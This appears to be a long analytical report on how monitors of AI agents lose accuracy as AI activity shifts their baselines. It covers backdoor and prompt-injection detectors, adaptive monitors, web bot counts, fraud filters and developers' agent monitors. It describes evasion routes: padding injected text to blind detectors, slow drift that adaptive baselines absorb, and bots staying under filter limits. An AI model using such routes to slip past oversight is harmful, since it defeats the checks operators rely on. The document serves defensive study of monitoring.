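Contamination can also distort the detection threshold, an effect that AUROC doesn't measure. The monitor sets its threshold to flag 10% of the reference set. If 30% of that set consists of failures, the monitor can flag at most a third of them, even with a perfect signal, because that third makes up the full 10%. With a clean set, the activation detector flagged 56% of failures. A detector can therefore keep its AUROC under contamination and still miss many more failures, unless the operator sets the threshold on cleaner data.

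### A different model playing the customer

The largest drop in AUROC came from changing the model that played the customer. In the first set of runs, that model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced it with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, and left the agent unchanged, the AUROC from text fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the AUROC from activations rose from 0.781 to 0.810.

Each set of runs had its own fresh baseline, but this did not prevent the loss. With the new customer, the text detector had less information for telling good runs from bad ones. It measures only what the agent wrote, and an agent's replies depend on what the customer says, so a new customer can change the wording of both good and bad runs. The activations come from the moment before the agent acts and may reflect its decision more than its wording, but this is a conjecture because Naagarajan and Streif don't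 identify what in the activations marks a failing run.

The new set's figures are uncertain because it contained only 13 successful runs. However, the larger set of 660 runs, which used the same open model to play the customer, gave nearly the same result for text. Some of the weakness came from combining two kinds of work. In the larger set, the AUROC for text was 0.694 on airline runs and 0.612 on shop runs, but only 0.551 on both together.

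This swap resembles what would happen if a company's customers began sending AI agents to deal with its service agent. The company would have changed nothing, so its release records would give no reason to check the monitor.

### Replacing the agent's model

Changing the agent's own model can be more disruptive. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) tested detectors for agents with a backdoor, a deliberately planted hidden behavior. Detectors trained on one model's traces were right 92.7% of the time on that model but 49.2% of the time on five others, where guessing would give 50%. A version that took account of which model produced each trace was right 90.6% of the time.

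*OpenClawBench* (2026) found a much smaller drop in performance on an unfamiliar model. Its detector, a language model trained on labeled traces from several agent models, had an F1-score of 0.767 on a model left out of its training, compared with 0.793 when the training included that model. Training on five models instead of one may have made the detector rely on signs that the models share. The test was also narrow, with 455 traces from a controlled set of tool tasks, and it covered general anomalies rather than backdoors.

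Normal behavior differs between models. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents based on five models solve puzzles like those in escape rooms. Agents based on DeepSeek-R1 never made an error in choosing the next puzzle, while those based on GPT-5.4 did so about a third of the time. But when the agents had to pick out a clue among distractions, DeepSeek-R1 failed more than half the time and GPT-5.4 less than 2% of the time. A baseline built on either model would poorly predict which mistakes the other makes.

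Ma and colleagues ran 25 detection methods on these traces. One detector was a language model given a few examples, and its AUROC differed by nearly 0.38 depending on which model had produced the traces. Methods that learned from labeled errors varied less and performed better overall. The best of them reached 0.88, while the best method that learned only from normal steps reached 0.70. Such labels are expensive in a real deployment, and an operator would need new ones repeatedly because old traces "expire" as models change.

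Monitors that read a model's activations can also go out of date when the model changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested such monitors by keeping them frozen while the model was updated. Most still worked after quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, but fine-tuning (further training on new data) often made them stale. The useful signal usually remained, but in a different direction from the one the monitor measured, and realigning the monitor sometimes repaired it without any labels. Naagarajan and Streif likewise warn that their baseline does not survive a change of agent, so its robustness to a new customer doesn't show that it is robust to a new model.

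*Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a company's usual change controls may miss a new model release because the provider, not the company, made the change. The paper proposes suspending the affected agent until the operator has discarded the old baseline and built a new one. This assumes that the operator learns of the new version.

### Rare attacks

Failures are common in these experiments, but successful attacks on a working agent are probably rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines how much this difference matters for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. In the eleven earlier evaluations the paper audits, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases.

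Several detectors were trained on labeled examples of hijacked and harmless sessions in AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent traces. One detector used the number of times the agent called each tool and ten other measurements of behavior, such as the number of steps and the length of the tools' results. Its AUROC was 0.879. With a threshold chosen to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data, it caught 77% of new attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions.

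By the base-rate formula, these figures give a precision of 7.6% if 2% of sessions are attacks. In 1,000 sessions, the operator would get 203 alerts, about 15 of them correct. A neural network that read the tool calls in order did better, with an AUROC of 0.936 and a precision of 23.8%, but it caught only 68% of attacks. Naagarajan and Streif's best combination of signals for detecting failures would also have low precision, at 6% if 1% of runs failed.

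Precision also depended on how closely the harmless sessions resembled attacks. AgentDrift includes difficult harmless sessions that look like attacks, and the first detector flagged 39% of these, compared with 12% of plain harmless sessions. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if every harmless session were plain and 3.9% if every one were difficult. Precision can therefore fall by two thirds with the same detector and attack rate if agents' harmless work starts to look more suspicious.

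### New tools

Agents also acquire new tools. Abbasi and colleagues tested how this affects detectors by hiding tool names from detectors that had learned to use those names. They compared the two detectors above with a simpler one that used only the ten measurements of behavior.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools familiar | AUROC, no tools familiar | False-positive rate, all familiar | False-positive rate, none familiar |
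|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Tool counts and behavior | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Neural network reading the sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |

The detector that performed best on familiar tools performed worst on unfamiliar ones. The ranking changed gradually as the share of tool calls using familiar tools fell. At 78%, the original ranking held, but at 48%, the detector with tool counts no longer outperformed the one without them.

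The reason is how the detectors represent tools that were absent from their training data. The detector that counts tool calls has no count for a new tool, so all its counts are zero in a session that uses only new tools. No training session looked like this, and the formula the detector learned happens to treat it as a sign of attack. When Abbasi and colleagues held out a whole field of work from training, such as banking or coding, this effect alone multiplied every session's estimated odds of being an attack by five to seven. The neural network has a symbol for unknown tools, but no training example used it, so the symbol's effect on the score was arbitrary.

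Abbasi and colleagues found a fairly simple remedy, which was to retrain the neural network with a fifth of the tool names replaced at random by the unknown symbol. The retrained network still had an AUROC of 0.794 when none of the tools were familiar, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. This repairs the handling of new tools, but the network still has no information about what a new tool does or whether an attacker would want to use it.

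Adjusting the threshold worked less well. For each field of work held out of training, the researchers took 200 unlabeled sessions and set the threshold to restore the original alert rate. This reduced the false-positive rate of the detector with tool counts from 50–72% to 22–31%. But for the neural network, if 2% of the sessions were attacks, recall fell to between 12% and 27%. A new threshold can reduce the number of alerts, but it can't improve how the detector ranks sessions, so when the ranking is poor, many of the suppressed alerts are correct.

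An attacker can also make a hijacked session look normal without moving any baseline. The behavioral measurements relied heavily on the length of tool results, and the attacker writes one of those results. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the text containing the hidden instructions, recall fell from 77% to 3% for the detector with tool counts and from 68% to zero for the neural network. They didn't check whether agents would still obey the longer text.

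### A second benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues then tested the AgentDrift-trained detectors on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark with recorded runs of five commercial models. None ranked hijacked sessions above harmless ones better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. Detectors of the same designs trained on AgentDojo itself reached between 0.74 and 1.00, so the task was learnable.

A detector based on word frequencies shows what may have gone wrong. It was almost perfect when trained and tested on the same benchmark, because it had learned clues that came from how the benchmark was made and had nothing to do with how a hijacked agent behaves. In AgentDrift, the string "2026" appeared in 74% of the plain harmless training sessions, but in only 5% of the attacked ones and none of the difficult harmless ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the attack texts appeared in nearly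 all hijacked sessions and in no harmless ones.

The two benchmarks differ in many ways, including their tools, their attacks and what counts as an attack. The result therefore doesn't measure how much worse a detector would perform as one company's agents gradually change, which should be easier to handle than a switch to an entirely different set of agents.

One monitor, AlignmentCheck from Meta's LlamaFirewall security software, did carry over. It has a language model compare each of an agent's actions with the user's request and the agent's earlier steps, then judge whether the action serves some goal other than the user's. It has no learned baseline of agent activity. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 as the judging model and 0.934 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so these results may somewhat overstate its performance.

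Under its standard rule, the monitor flags a session if it flags any step. The last column gives its precision, assuming 2% of sessions are attacks.

| Judging model | Benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | AgentDrift | 85% | 22% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 4% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | 5.4% |

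Even the best combination would produce about two false alerts for every correct one, and its model was the worst of the four on the other benchmark. Comparing an action with a request avoids one problem with baselines, since an action doesn't become acceptable just because agents often do it. But someone still has to decide how many objections should count as an alarm.

### A threshold that depends on the workload

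A monitor can also keep most of its ability to rank cases while its threshold becomes wrong. Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) found this in *SpecGuard* with a monitor for backdoors in language models. This monitor watches individual responses instead of agent traces, but like agent monitors, it has to set a baseline from normal traffic.

SpecGuard looks for backdoor activity using data already produced by speculative decoding, a common method for speeding up language models. A small draft model proposes the next few words, and the main model accepts or rejects them. When a secret trigger activates a backdoor planted in the main model, the main model's output departs from what the draft model predicts, and the share of accepted words usually drops. SpecGuard raises an alert when that share is too far from its normal level.

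That normal level depends on what people ask the model to do. Without any attack, the average share of accepted words was about 0.68 for news summaries and 0.83 for math problems. If an operator who had only seen math problems set the threshold at 0.75 and users then turned to summaries, the monitor would flag the average harmless response. A threshold low enough for summaries would let a backdoor reduce the share further on math problems before the monitor flagged it.

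Wen and colleagues found that the detector's ranking remained mostly accurate, with AUROCs of at least 0.965 on three kinds of work and 0.874 on summaries, the hardest kind. They therefore advise operators to keep the detector and reset its thresholds using recent traffic.

This advice depends on nearly all recent traffic being harmless. If a backdoor fired often enough during recalibration, its responses would widen the normal range. But the draft model limits the drift, because the operator can keep it unchanged while updating the main model and the threshold. Each new response is still compared with the same independent model, even if the level of agreement that counts as normal has changed.

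### A monitor that updates continuously

The tests so far either left the baseline alone or rebuilt it once. In *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, Shukla (2025) tested AMDM, which monitors AI agents and updates at every step. It tracks around 15 quantities, such as delays, costs and user feedback, and expresses each one relative to its average and spread over the last 80 observations. It then combines them into five scores that cover areas such as efficiency and safety.

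Each score *S* has a baseline *b* that follows the rule

new *b* = 0.25*S* + 0.75*b*.

This is the same kind of update as in the card example, but the newest value gets a weight of 25% instead of about 2%. AMDM raises an alert when a score is too many standard deviations from its baseline. A second test checks the five scores together, so it can flag an unusual combination, such as a jump in efficiency with a fall in safety.

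In simulated workflows, AMDM detected agents straying from their assigned goal after 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed thresholds. Its false-positive rate was 0.9%, compared with 4.5% for fixed thresholds. Each half of the method was slower by itself, with detection taking 9.8 seconds using only the moving baselines and 10.1 seconds using only the combined test.

These results concern how fast the monitor detects a change, but a baseline that adapts quickly also loses the old behavior quickly. AMDM updates its baseline with every observation, including those it has flagged. Suppose a score jumps by six standard deviations and stays there, and the alert limit is three. The gap to the baseline is 4.5 standard deviations after the first update, 3.4 after the second and 2.5 after the third. The first test therefore raises two alerts and stops, even if we ignore the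 widening of the spread. The combined test may continue for longer. But after 80 observations, the window contains only the new behavior, which now counts as average, so neither test can detect it.

Shukla also used two weeks of records from an AI assistant for office workers. The records contained 8,400 events, and two people had marked the anomalies. At that pace, 80 events take a little over three hours. An agent that began to misbehave overnight could look normal by the time anyone arrived at work, unless somebody acted on the first alerts.

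A monitor can update more selectively by learning only from alerts that people have checked. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes such a system, which compares prompts to an agent with examples of good and bad prompts. When a bad example triggers an alert, a person can label the alert correct or false. Each correct alert multiplies the example's weight by 1.1, and each false one multiplies it by 0.7, down to a minimum weight of 0.05.

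At those rates, an example keeps its weight only if about 79% of its labeled alerts are correct. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, precision at a 2% attack rate was mostly below 25%. With alerts of that quality, honest labeling would reduce nearly every example to the minimum weight, and the monitor would lose its sensitivity even without poisoning. *Nautilus Compass* compares the old and new weights on a standard test, which could reveal the damage before the update takes effect. An adaptive defense can also become too strict. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that an attacker can cause a lasting loss of availability in a defense that learns from real attacks.

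### Months of use

Shukla's two-week test appears to be the longest published run of an adaptive monitor on real AI activity. Nobody seems to have let a baseline update for months while agents changed, then tested whether it still detected harm it had detected at the start. The experiments with Llama, AgentDrift and SpecGuard compare conditions before and after a single change, so they can't show whether many small updates would add up, as the theory of slow-drift evasion predicts, or whether routine recalibration would keep correcting them.

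*Agent Drift* (2026) uses simulation to study agents over long periods. It projects that behavior could deteriorate in nearly half of long-running agents and that their success rate could fall by 42%. These figures depend on how the simulation makes agents change, so an operator can't use them to decide how often to recalibrate.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed an agent that a company had deployed, though it measured the agent's quality and not a learned baseline. The agent's performance sometimes changed when the company had recorded no new release, so recalibrating only after releases would have missed some changes. The group of raters also changed, which hid a real improvement until the analysis corrected for it. A monitor that relies on human verdicts to decide which runs are normal could drift in the same way, even if the agent's behavior stayed the same.

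## Measurements and reports from websites, payments and company security

Outside the laboratory, how far a baseline has drifted depends largely on how much of the activity it learns from comes from AI. The best counts come from websites, because companies that sell bot detection publish what they see on their customers' sites. Their figures range from less than 0.1% to more than 50%, mostly because they count different things.

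Some of these counts combine three kinds of software. Crawlers copy pages for search engines or for training AI models. Simple bots follow a script, for example to collect prices or try stolen passwords. AI agents acting for people browse, fill in forms and sometimes pay. Crawlers can overload a server without reaching a checkout, so even a huge number of them needn't change what a fraud filter has learned about purchases. Agents' activity goes into the same records as that of human customers.

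### One visitor in 500

Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted 9.8 million website visitors over 30 days and found that 0.2% were AI agents and 44% were bots. Excluding bots, agents made up 0.35% of visitors. An agent here means an assistant, such as Meta's Muse or OpenAI's Dots, that operates a real browser for its user.

The data come from Telltale Bot, a detection service that Packer's firm, Quantable, sells. Because Quantable sells agent detection, it has a reason to find many agents, which makes its low figure for them more believable. But the service was two months old and had a few dozen customers, and Packer thinks people mostly sign up when they already suspect a bot problem, which would inflate the 44% figure.

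Cloudflare reports a bot share above 60% from a far larger sample. Packer attributes much of the difference to what each company can see. Telltale Bot counts only visitors whose browser runs JavaScript, the code that makes pages interactive. Cloudflare counts every request for a page, including those from simple programs that download only the text. When Packer looked only at Cloudflare's requests for JSON, a data format that web applications use, the bot share was 39%.

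Counting requests instead of visitors also raises the measured share of bots. If 90 people read five pages each and ten crawlers fetch 60 pages each, bots are 10% of visitors but 57% of requests. A counting script on the page records none of these crawlers if they don't run JavaScript.

### What the larger figures contain

Most bot requests on Cloudflare's network do not come from agents acting for people. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) reports that AI bots made an average of 4.2% of requests for web pages over the year. Google's main crawler, which serves both its search engine and its AI training, made another 4.5%. In early December 2025, people made 47% of requests and bots unrelated to AI made 44%. Crawling in response to chatbot users' questions grew more than fifteenfold during the year, but crawling for training data, at its peak, was 32 times as large.

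By June 2026, bots made 57.4% of requests for web content, according to PPC Land, a news site about online marketing. It also reports that training crawlers accounted for 50.6% of "the total" and search crawlers for 10.7%. These two figures add up to 61.3%, more than the share for all bots, so they are presumably percentages of crawler traffic.

In IBM's *The web's top user?*, two IBM staff members questioned what the June figure shows. Rynne Whitnah said it largely captures scraping and indexing, which have outnumbered human visits for a long time. Sandi Besen pointed out that a single question to a research agent may set off 20 searches. Requests can therefore grow much faster than the number of people using agents.

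Other companies use the word "agent" for crawlers. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reports that DataDome, which sells bot protection, divided a year of traffic on its customers' sites into humans (73.4%), bad bots (15.4%), good bots (9.9%) and AI agents (1.25%). The AI agent category includes crawlers that collect text for language models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports that DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, half of them from two Meta crawlers. Agentic browsers, the part of the category that acts for people, made 58.2 million requests in September, less than 1% of the category's total for an average month.

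The data company 51Degrees found that AI companies' bots accounted for 13% of more than three billion website visits in the year to May 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. In *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, Benjamin (2026) describes these bots as harvesting content and identifies Amazon's crawler as the most active.

The newest count of agents is *What AI Agents Did on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026* (2026), from Microsoft's free web analytics service, Clarity. It covers 979 shopping sites, which Microsoft chose because they had the most agent traffic. On the busiest day, November 28, these sites received 497,870 agent sessions and about 546 million human ones.

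| Source | What it counts | Bots of all kinds | Agents acting for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPC Land on Cloudflare, June 2026 | Requests for web content | 57.4% | Not separated |
| Rijo on DataDome, July 2025 to June 2026 | Requests to customers' sites | About 27% | Not separated |
| Packer, November 2026 | Visitors whose browser runs JavaScript | 44% | 0.2% |
| Microsoft Clarity, November 28, 2026 | Human and agent sessions at 979 shops | Not counted | 0.09% |

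DataDome's bot share is lower than Cloudflare's partly because about 60% of its customers already use another company's network to filter out simple bots. Its share may also be pushed up, because sites that pay for bot protection may attract more attacks. Clarity ranked shops by their number of agent sessions, which favors very large shops. Those shops also have the most human visitors, so their share of agents is low.

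### How much this can have moved a baseline

In the earlier example of a site that counts requests per minute, a 0.2% share of agents hardly raised the threshold, and the thief could hide only once the share passed about 3.5%. If real agents resemble the hypothetical ones in that example, they have barely changed the baseline of an average website.

Ordinary bots could have moved the baseline more than the agents. Suppose a filter misses 5% of the bots in Packer's sample, a rate made up for illustration. The site would then count those bots as people. They would be 2.2% of all visitors, eleven times the agents' share, and 3.8% of the visitors counted as people. An operator should therefore check the bot filter before blaming agents for a drifting baseline.

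Agent traffic also varies widely between websites, which averages don't show. In November, Clarity's 979 shops received about 400 agent sessions each per day. The 230,511 websites in an earlier Clarity study, which covered four weeks in August and September, averaged less than one a day by Packer's calculation. Agents also visit the pages that monitors watch most closely. In DataDome's sample of Muse traffic, 8.9% of requests went to forms, logins, shopping carts, payment pages and account creation. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that over 65% of the customers of Arkose Labs, another seller of bot protection, had encountered agents on logins, registrations or checkouts. That figure measures how many companies have seen agents on those pages, not how much of the activity there comes from agents.

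Published figures on agents at the checkout use different units, so they can't be compared directly. Clarity's earlier study found checkout activity in 25% of agent sessions, compared with 15% of human ones. Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, reports that 1.9% of agent requests reached a checkout in October on sites protected by the security company HUMAN. In Clarity's November data, 0.2% of agent sessions included a purchase. These figures could all be right, because a session contains many requests and many shoppers who open a checkout page don't pay.

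The 25% figure is the least certain of these. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans* that it rests on about 1.2 million sessions, although the study's headline gives 5.2 million. Clarity also infers some actions from button text, which can produce false positives. It can't separate the agent's part of a session from the user's, so a person may have pressed the button.

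### Growth and turnover

Agent traffic is growing fast enough that last quarter's average is a poor guide to current traffic. On the sites that HUMAN protects, agent requests in October were 2.6 times September's and about eight times August's. *Agents act, LLMs recommend, People browse* (Naghdy, 2026) reports that Clarity's weekly agent sessions nearly doubled in three weeks to almost two million. Pogorelec reports that the growth DataDome measured had made bot policies based on the previous quarter's averages out of date, though crawlers caused most of that growth.

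The mix of agents changes too. Meta launched Muse on September 8, and Muse sent 59% of the agent requests that HUMAN recorded in October. Given HUMAN's growth figures, that is nearly five times as many requests as all agents together sent in August. DataDome saw traffic from Perplexity's Comet browser fall by 65% between July and September. A baseline of agent behavior learned in August would therefore mostly describe products that sent a minority of agent requests by October.

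Business decisions can also change agents' behavior for a few days. Over the Black Friday weekend, Meta offered Muse users $25 after their first $100 purchase. From that Friday to Cyber Monday, Muse's daily sessions were 53% above the average of the previous nine days, and its sessions with purchases nearly doubled. Holiday shopping explains some of the increase, since human traffic also rose. A shop's monitor would detect a sudden rise in agent purchases, but nothing in the traffic would show that a promotion was under way.

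### Every count depends on a classifier

A company can count only the agents it recognizes, and its method of recognizing them can become outdated like any other detector. Clarity's study of August and September looked for agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In Clarity's November data, Muse accounted for 3.0 million of 5.1 million agent sessions. A count limited to the earlier three companies' agents would have missed about six in ten of those sessions. Some of the growth between two such reports can therefore come from a longer list of known agents.

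Lagonsin reports that 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions in Arkose's data included no verified identity. A visitor that uses ChatGPT's name may also be something else. Benjamin notes that scrapers working for AI companies under other names could appear in 51Degrees' data as ordinary bots or as people.

A small error rate also matters more when the true share is small. Packer's 0.2% corresponds to about 19,600 visitors. If the detector mistook one in 1,000 of the other visitors for an agent, it would produce about 9,800 false detections, half of the reported number. If it recognized only half of the real agents, the true number would be twice the number it correctly identified. Packer doesn't give either error rate, and the laboratory tests can't supply them because they used different detectors.

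These errors are a particular problem for tracking drift. If agents get better at passing as people, the measured share of agents can stay flat or fall while the true share rises. An operator who used the measured share to decide when to rebuild a baseline would wait too long.

### Bots in Wikipedia's count of readers

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found an error of this kind in its own statistics. In June 2025, staff opened a public ticket, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rise in May 2025 Reader metrics* (2025), after a steep rise in page views that the system classed as human. Most of the increase came from Brazil, where views had risen from 275 million to 1.5 billion in a year. The statistics also showed 300 million separate devices there, far more than the country's population.

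Bots had got through because of the order in which the filter applied its rules. The filter grouped requests by a signature based partly on the identifying information a browser sends. It classed any signature with fewer than ten page views in a period as human, and applied its other tests only to the rest. One of those tests caught any visitor making more than 30 page views a minute. A bot that made eight requests in ten seconds and then changed its signature was classed as human before it reached that test, even though its rate was 48 requests a minute.

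Engineers planned to apply the speed test earlier. They also looked for addresses that behaved like parts of one network. The bots seemed to follow every link on a page, including links to "diffs", which show what changed between two versions of an article. When several signatures requested diffs of the same article within a short time, the engineers added their addresses to a list.

The engineers tried the new filter on two days of traffic, apparently from Brazil only. It removed 3–4% of supposedly human views on April 12, before the surge, and about 85% on May 25, which brought the remaining traffic close to its earlier level. We can't tell whether the 3–4% were real readers or bots that were already present. The engineers worked on reducing false positives before they deployed the filter.

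heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that the Foundation recounted its data for March to August after the change. The ticket had shown worldwide human page views 9% above the previous year. According to the Pew Research Center, the Foundation reported in October 2025 that they had fallen by roughly 8%. The recount showed a decline where the earlier count had shown growth, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same months.

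Wikimedia's filter used fixed rules, so this isn't a case of an adaptive baseline absorbing bots. But an adaptive baseline could go wrong if it learned from the filter's output. A monitor that learned the habits of "human" readers in Brazil from the May 25 data would have learned mostly from bots. Fixed rules also can't guarantee a clean record of human activity when bots can stay below a limit.

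Brazilian traffic had been rising since January, but staff opened the ticket only in June, after a sharp jump. They compared the figures with those from a year earlier, which the bots could not change. A comparison with the previous month might have missed the gradual part of the rise. Wikimedia normally deletes its detailed request data after 90 days, so staff had to extend that limit to keep enough data for the recount.

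Another ticket, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Sudden traffic increase on 1 November 2025*, describes a rise in traffic after the new filter was introduced. The rise seemed to affect Wikipedias in Latin-script languages, and staff thought bots were the likely cause. In early 2026 the ticket was still open, and users were complaining that the statistics had become unreliable.

Nobody has shown that people's AI agents caused either rise. The behavior the engineers described in the first case resembles crawling. Crawlers' share of traffic also depends on how it is measured. Petrillo and Müller report in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that bots made 35% of Wikimedia's page views but 65% of the traffic that took the most resources to serve. People mostly read popular pages, which nearby servers store copies of, while crawlers also request obscure pages that the main data centers have to supply.

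### Payment signals that agents weaken

For payments, most available accounts come from companies that sell fraud detection, and they describe mechanisms more than measurements. One of these companies, FICO, which is best known for credit scores, argues in *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* that speed is no longer useful evidence of fraud, because an authorized agent can make hundreds of purchases in seconds.

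Banks can also study how a customer types, moves the mouse or pauses before paying, but an agent that buys through a direct software connection leaves none of these traces. The filter therefore needs a rule for missing data. In the experiments with hijacked agents, a detector handled missing data badly by treating a session with no familiar tools as a sign of attack.

A customer's device history also becomes less useful. A bank or shop may trust a purchase more when it comes from the phone and home connection the customer normally uses. Muse works from its own computer in the cloud, and 99.3% of its requests in DataDome's sample came from cloud and content-delivery networks. A filter that favors home connections can therefore misclassify an honest Muse user as a bot in a data center.

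Attempts to separate honest agents from fraudulent ones can run into the same trouble. In ASIS International's *Defending Against Online Fraud in the Age of Agentic AI*, Frank Teruel, chief operating officer of Arkose Labs, writes that legitimate and malicious agents have identical technical characteristics. Yet he also recommends looking for technical traces of fraudsters' agents, such as signs of a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). Muse runs in a virtual machine, so a check that relied on this sign alone would flag its honest users.

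Diarmuid Thoma makes a more moderate claim in *Agentic Commerce* (Thoma, 2026), an article for the Merchant Risk Council, a trade association for fraud prevention. Thoma, of AtData, a company that sells identity data based on email addresses, argues that automation by itself is no longer a clear sign of risk. He thinks the baseline still exists but is harder to interpret without more context. He also writes that fraudsters' agents adjust their pace and learn where a platform's thresholds lie. An adversary would need to do both for slow-drift evasion, but Thoma gives no example or figure.

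FICO says that banks have no baseline yet for normal agent behavior, and that the data behind today's fraud models include no customers who use agents. This fits the low number of agent purchases. Clarity's 979 shops had 10,251 agent sessions with a purchase over 13 days, on average less than one per shop per day. At that rate, few shops' purchase baselines can have changed much because of agents that use a browser. These figures don't include purchases through direct software connections, so baselines could have changed more at a shop or bank with many customers who buy that way.

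Both companies recommend that models learn more from behavior. FICO offers a model that learns the pattern of each customer or other party, so a bank doesn't have to wait for the industry to agree on what normal agent behavior is. But as the theory showed, a baseline for a single account is also easier to poison if an attacker takes over the agent that makes most of the account's purchases. Thoma recommends following identities over long periods and updating models with real outcomes. Long histories may help, but fraud labels arrive late and miss some fraud.

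### Losses and false declines

If baselines have become less accurate, this should affect how much fraud filters miss and how many honest purchases they decline. FICO cites projections that fraud linked to generative AI could exceed $58.3 billion by 2030, and that losses in the US could exceed $40 billion by 2027. These projections cover scams and other criminal uses of AI, so even if they prove correct, they won't show how much fraud got through because a filter had come to treat agent activity as normal.

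Neither FICO nor Thoma gives a measured rate of false declines for purchases by agents. Few banks could easily produce one if FICO is right that many of their systems can't tell an agent from a person. A bank can compare decline rates for agents and people only if it knows which payments came from agents. If it marks only the agents that identify themselves, it will measure the most cooperative agents and count the rest as people.

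Overall loss figures wouldn't be enough either. Suppose agents make 1% of purchases, and those purchases attract as much fraud per purchase as the rest. If the share of fraud that gets through doubles for agents' purchases but stays the same for others, total fraud losses rise by only 1%, which a busy holiday season could easily hide.

### When accountants run code

Company security provides an example of a warning sign losing its value, though the evidence is one executive's account. Houston Hopkins, head of security at Abnormal AI, says in *When the Baseline Changes* (Britton and Harrison, 2026) that PowerShell activity from an accounting team used to suggest that an intruder had taken over an account. Accountants rarely had a reason to use PowerShell, a tool for running commands and scripts on Windows computers. Hopkins says this sign no longer works because accountants now use language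 models to write code.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a rule flags any use of PowerShell on accountants' computers. An intruder runs it once a year, and the accountants between them run it twice a year for harmless reasons, so one alert in three is correct. If 20 accountants start running AI-written scripts once a week for 50 weeks, they add 1,000 harmless alerts, and only about one alert in 1,000 is correct. Recall stays the same until the company switches the rule off or lets the monitor learn that scripts are normal in accounting.

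This could happen with very little AI activity overall. Twenty scripts a week would hardly be visible in the records of a large company, but they would greatly change the baseline of a department that had almost none before. The low share of agents on public websites also doesn't contradict Hopkins, because he is describing employees who use AI tools, and a count of website visitors doesn't cover them.

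Hopkins doesn't report how many alerts there were before and after the change. He also works for a company that sells behavioral monitoring. His colleague Mike Britton argues in the same article that AI has finally made it practical to model each person's behavior, and that behavior will always be the strongest indicator of an attack. Both can be right if the new monitors use more context, such as which files a script opens and where it sends them. But accountants who have just begun to write scripts have no stable history for such a monitor to learn, and Britton doesn't provide a test showing that it works for them.

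Security teams could check the claim with records many already have. They would need to count PowerShell alerts by department for a year before and after employees received coding assistants, and find out how many were real intrusions. A rise in harmless alerts would confirm that PowerShell use had become a less precise sign of an intrusion. To test whether monitors had also begun to miss intrusions, a team would have to run simulated attacks from accountants' computers, because real intrusions are too rare to measure this.

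### Has a drifting baseline hidden real harm?

None of these reports documents an incident in which a monitor missed something harmful because its baseline had come to include AI activity. Wikimedia's case comes closest, but fixed rules applied in the wrong order caused the error, and the error's main documented effect was on reader statistics. Hopkins and FICO describe signals that have become less useful, but neither names an intrusion or fraud that went undetected as a result.

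This lack of reports is only weak evidence that such incidents don't happen. Companies that sell monitoring publish traffic counts much more readily than accounts of their own failures. Even when a company discovers harm that raised no alert, it may record that the monitor missed it without recording why.

To establish the cause, an investigator would have to run the old baseline on the record of the incident. If the old baseline raised an alert and the current one didn't, drift would be a plausible explanation. The investigator could then rebuild the current baseline without the AI activity, using the same threshold rule, and see whether the alert returned. This requires saved baselines, detailed records from before the change, and labels showing which activity came from AI. With a 90-day limit like Wikimedia's, a company that discovered an intrusion six months later would already have deleted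 the records it needed.

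## How AI developers' monitors set and check their idea of normal

AI developers also monitor their own agents, but often without a saved baseline that an investigator could rerun. The monitor is usually a language model that reads an agent trace and judges whether the agent did something it shouldn't have, so nobody has to calculate an average of past activity. The judgment still depends on an idea of normal, which is spread across the monitor's written instructions, the model's training, the alert threshold, the filters that remove false alarms, and the habits of the people who read the alerts.

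No AI developer has reported that its monitor's baseline of normal drifted as agents became more common. But the results that OpenAI and Anthropic have published don't establish whether their monitors drifted.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads the full conversation, including the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It checks for behavior that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules. Within 30 minutes after a session ends, it assigns a category and a severity level, and staff investigate suspicious cases.

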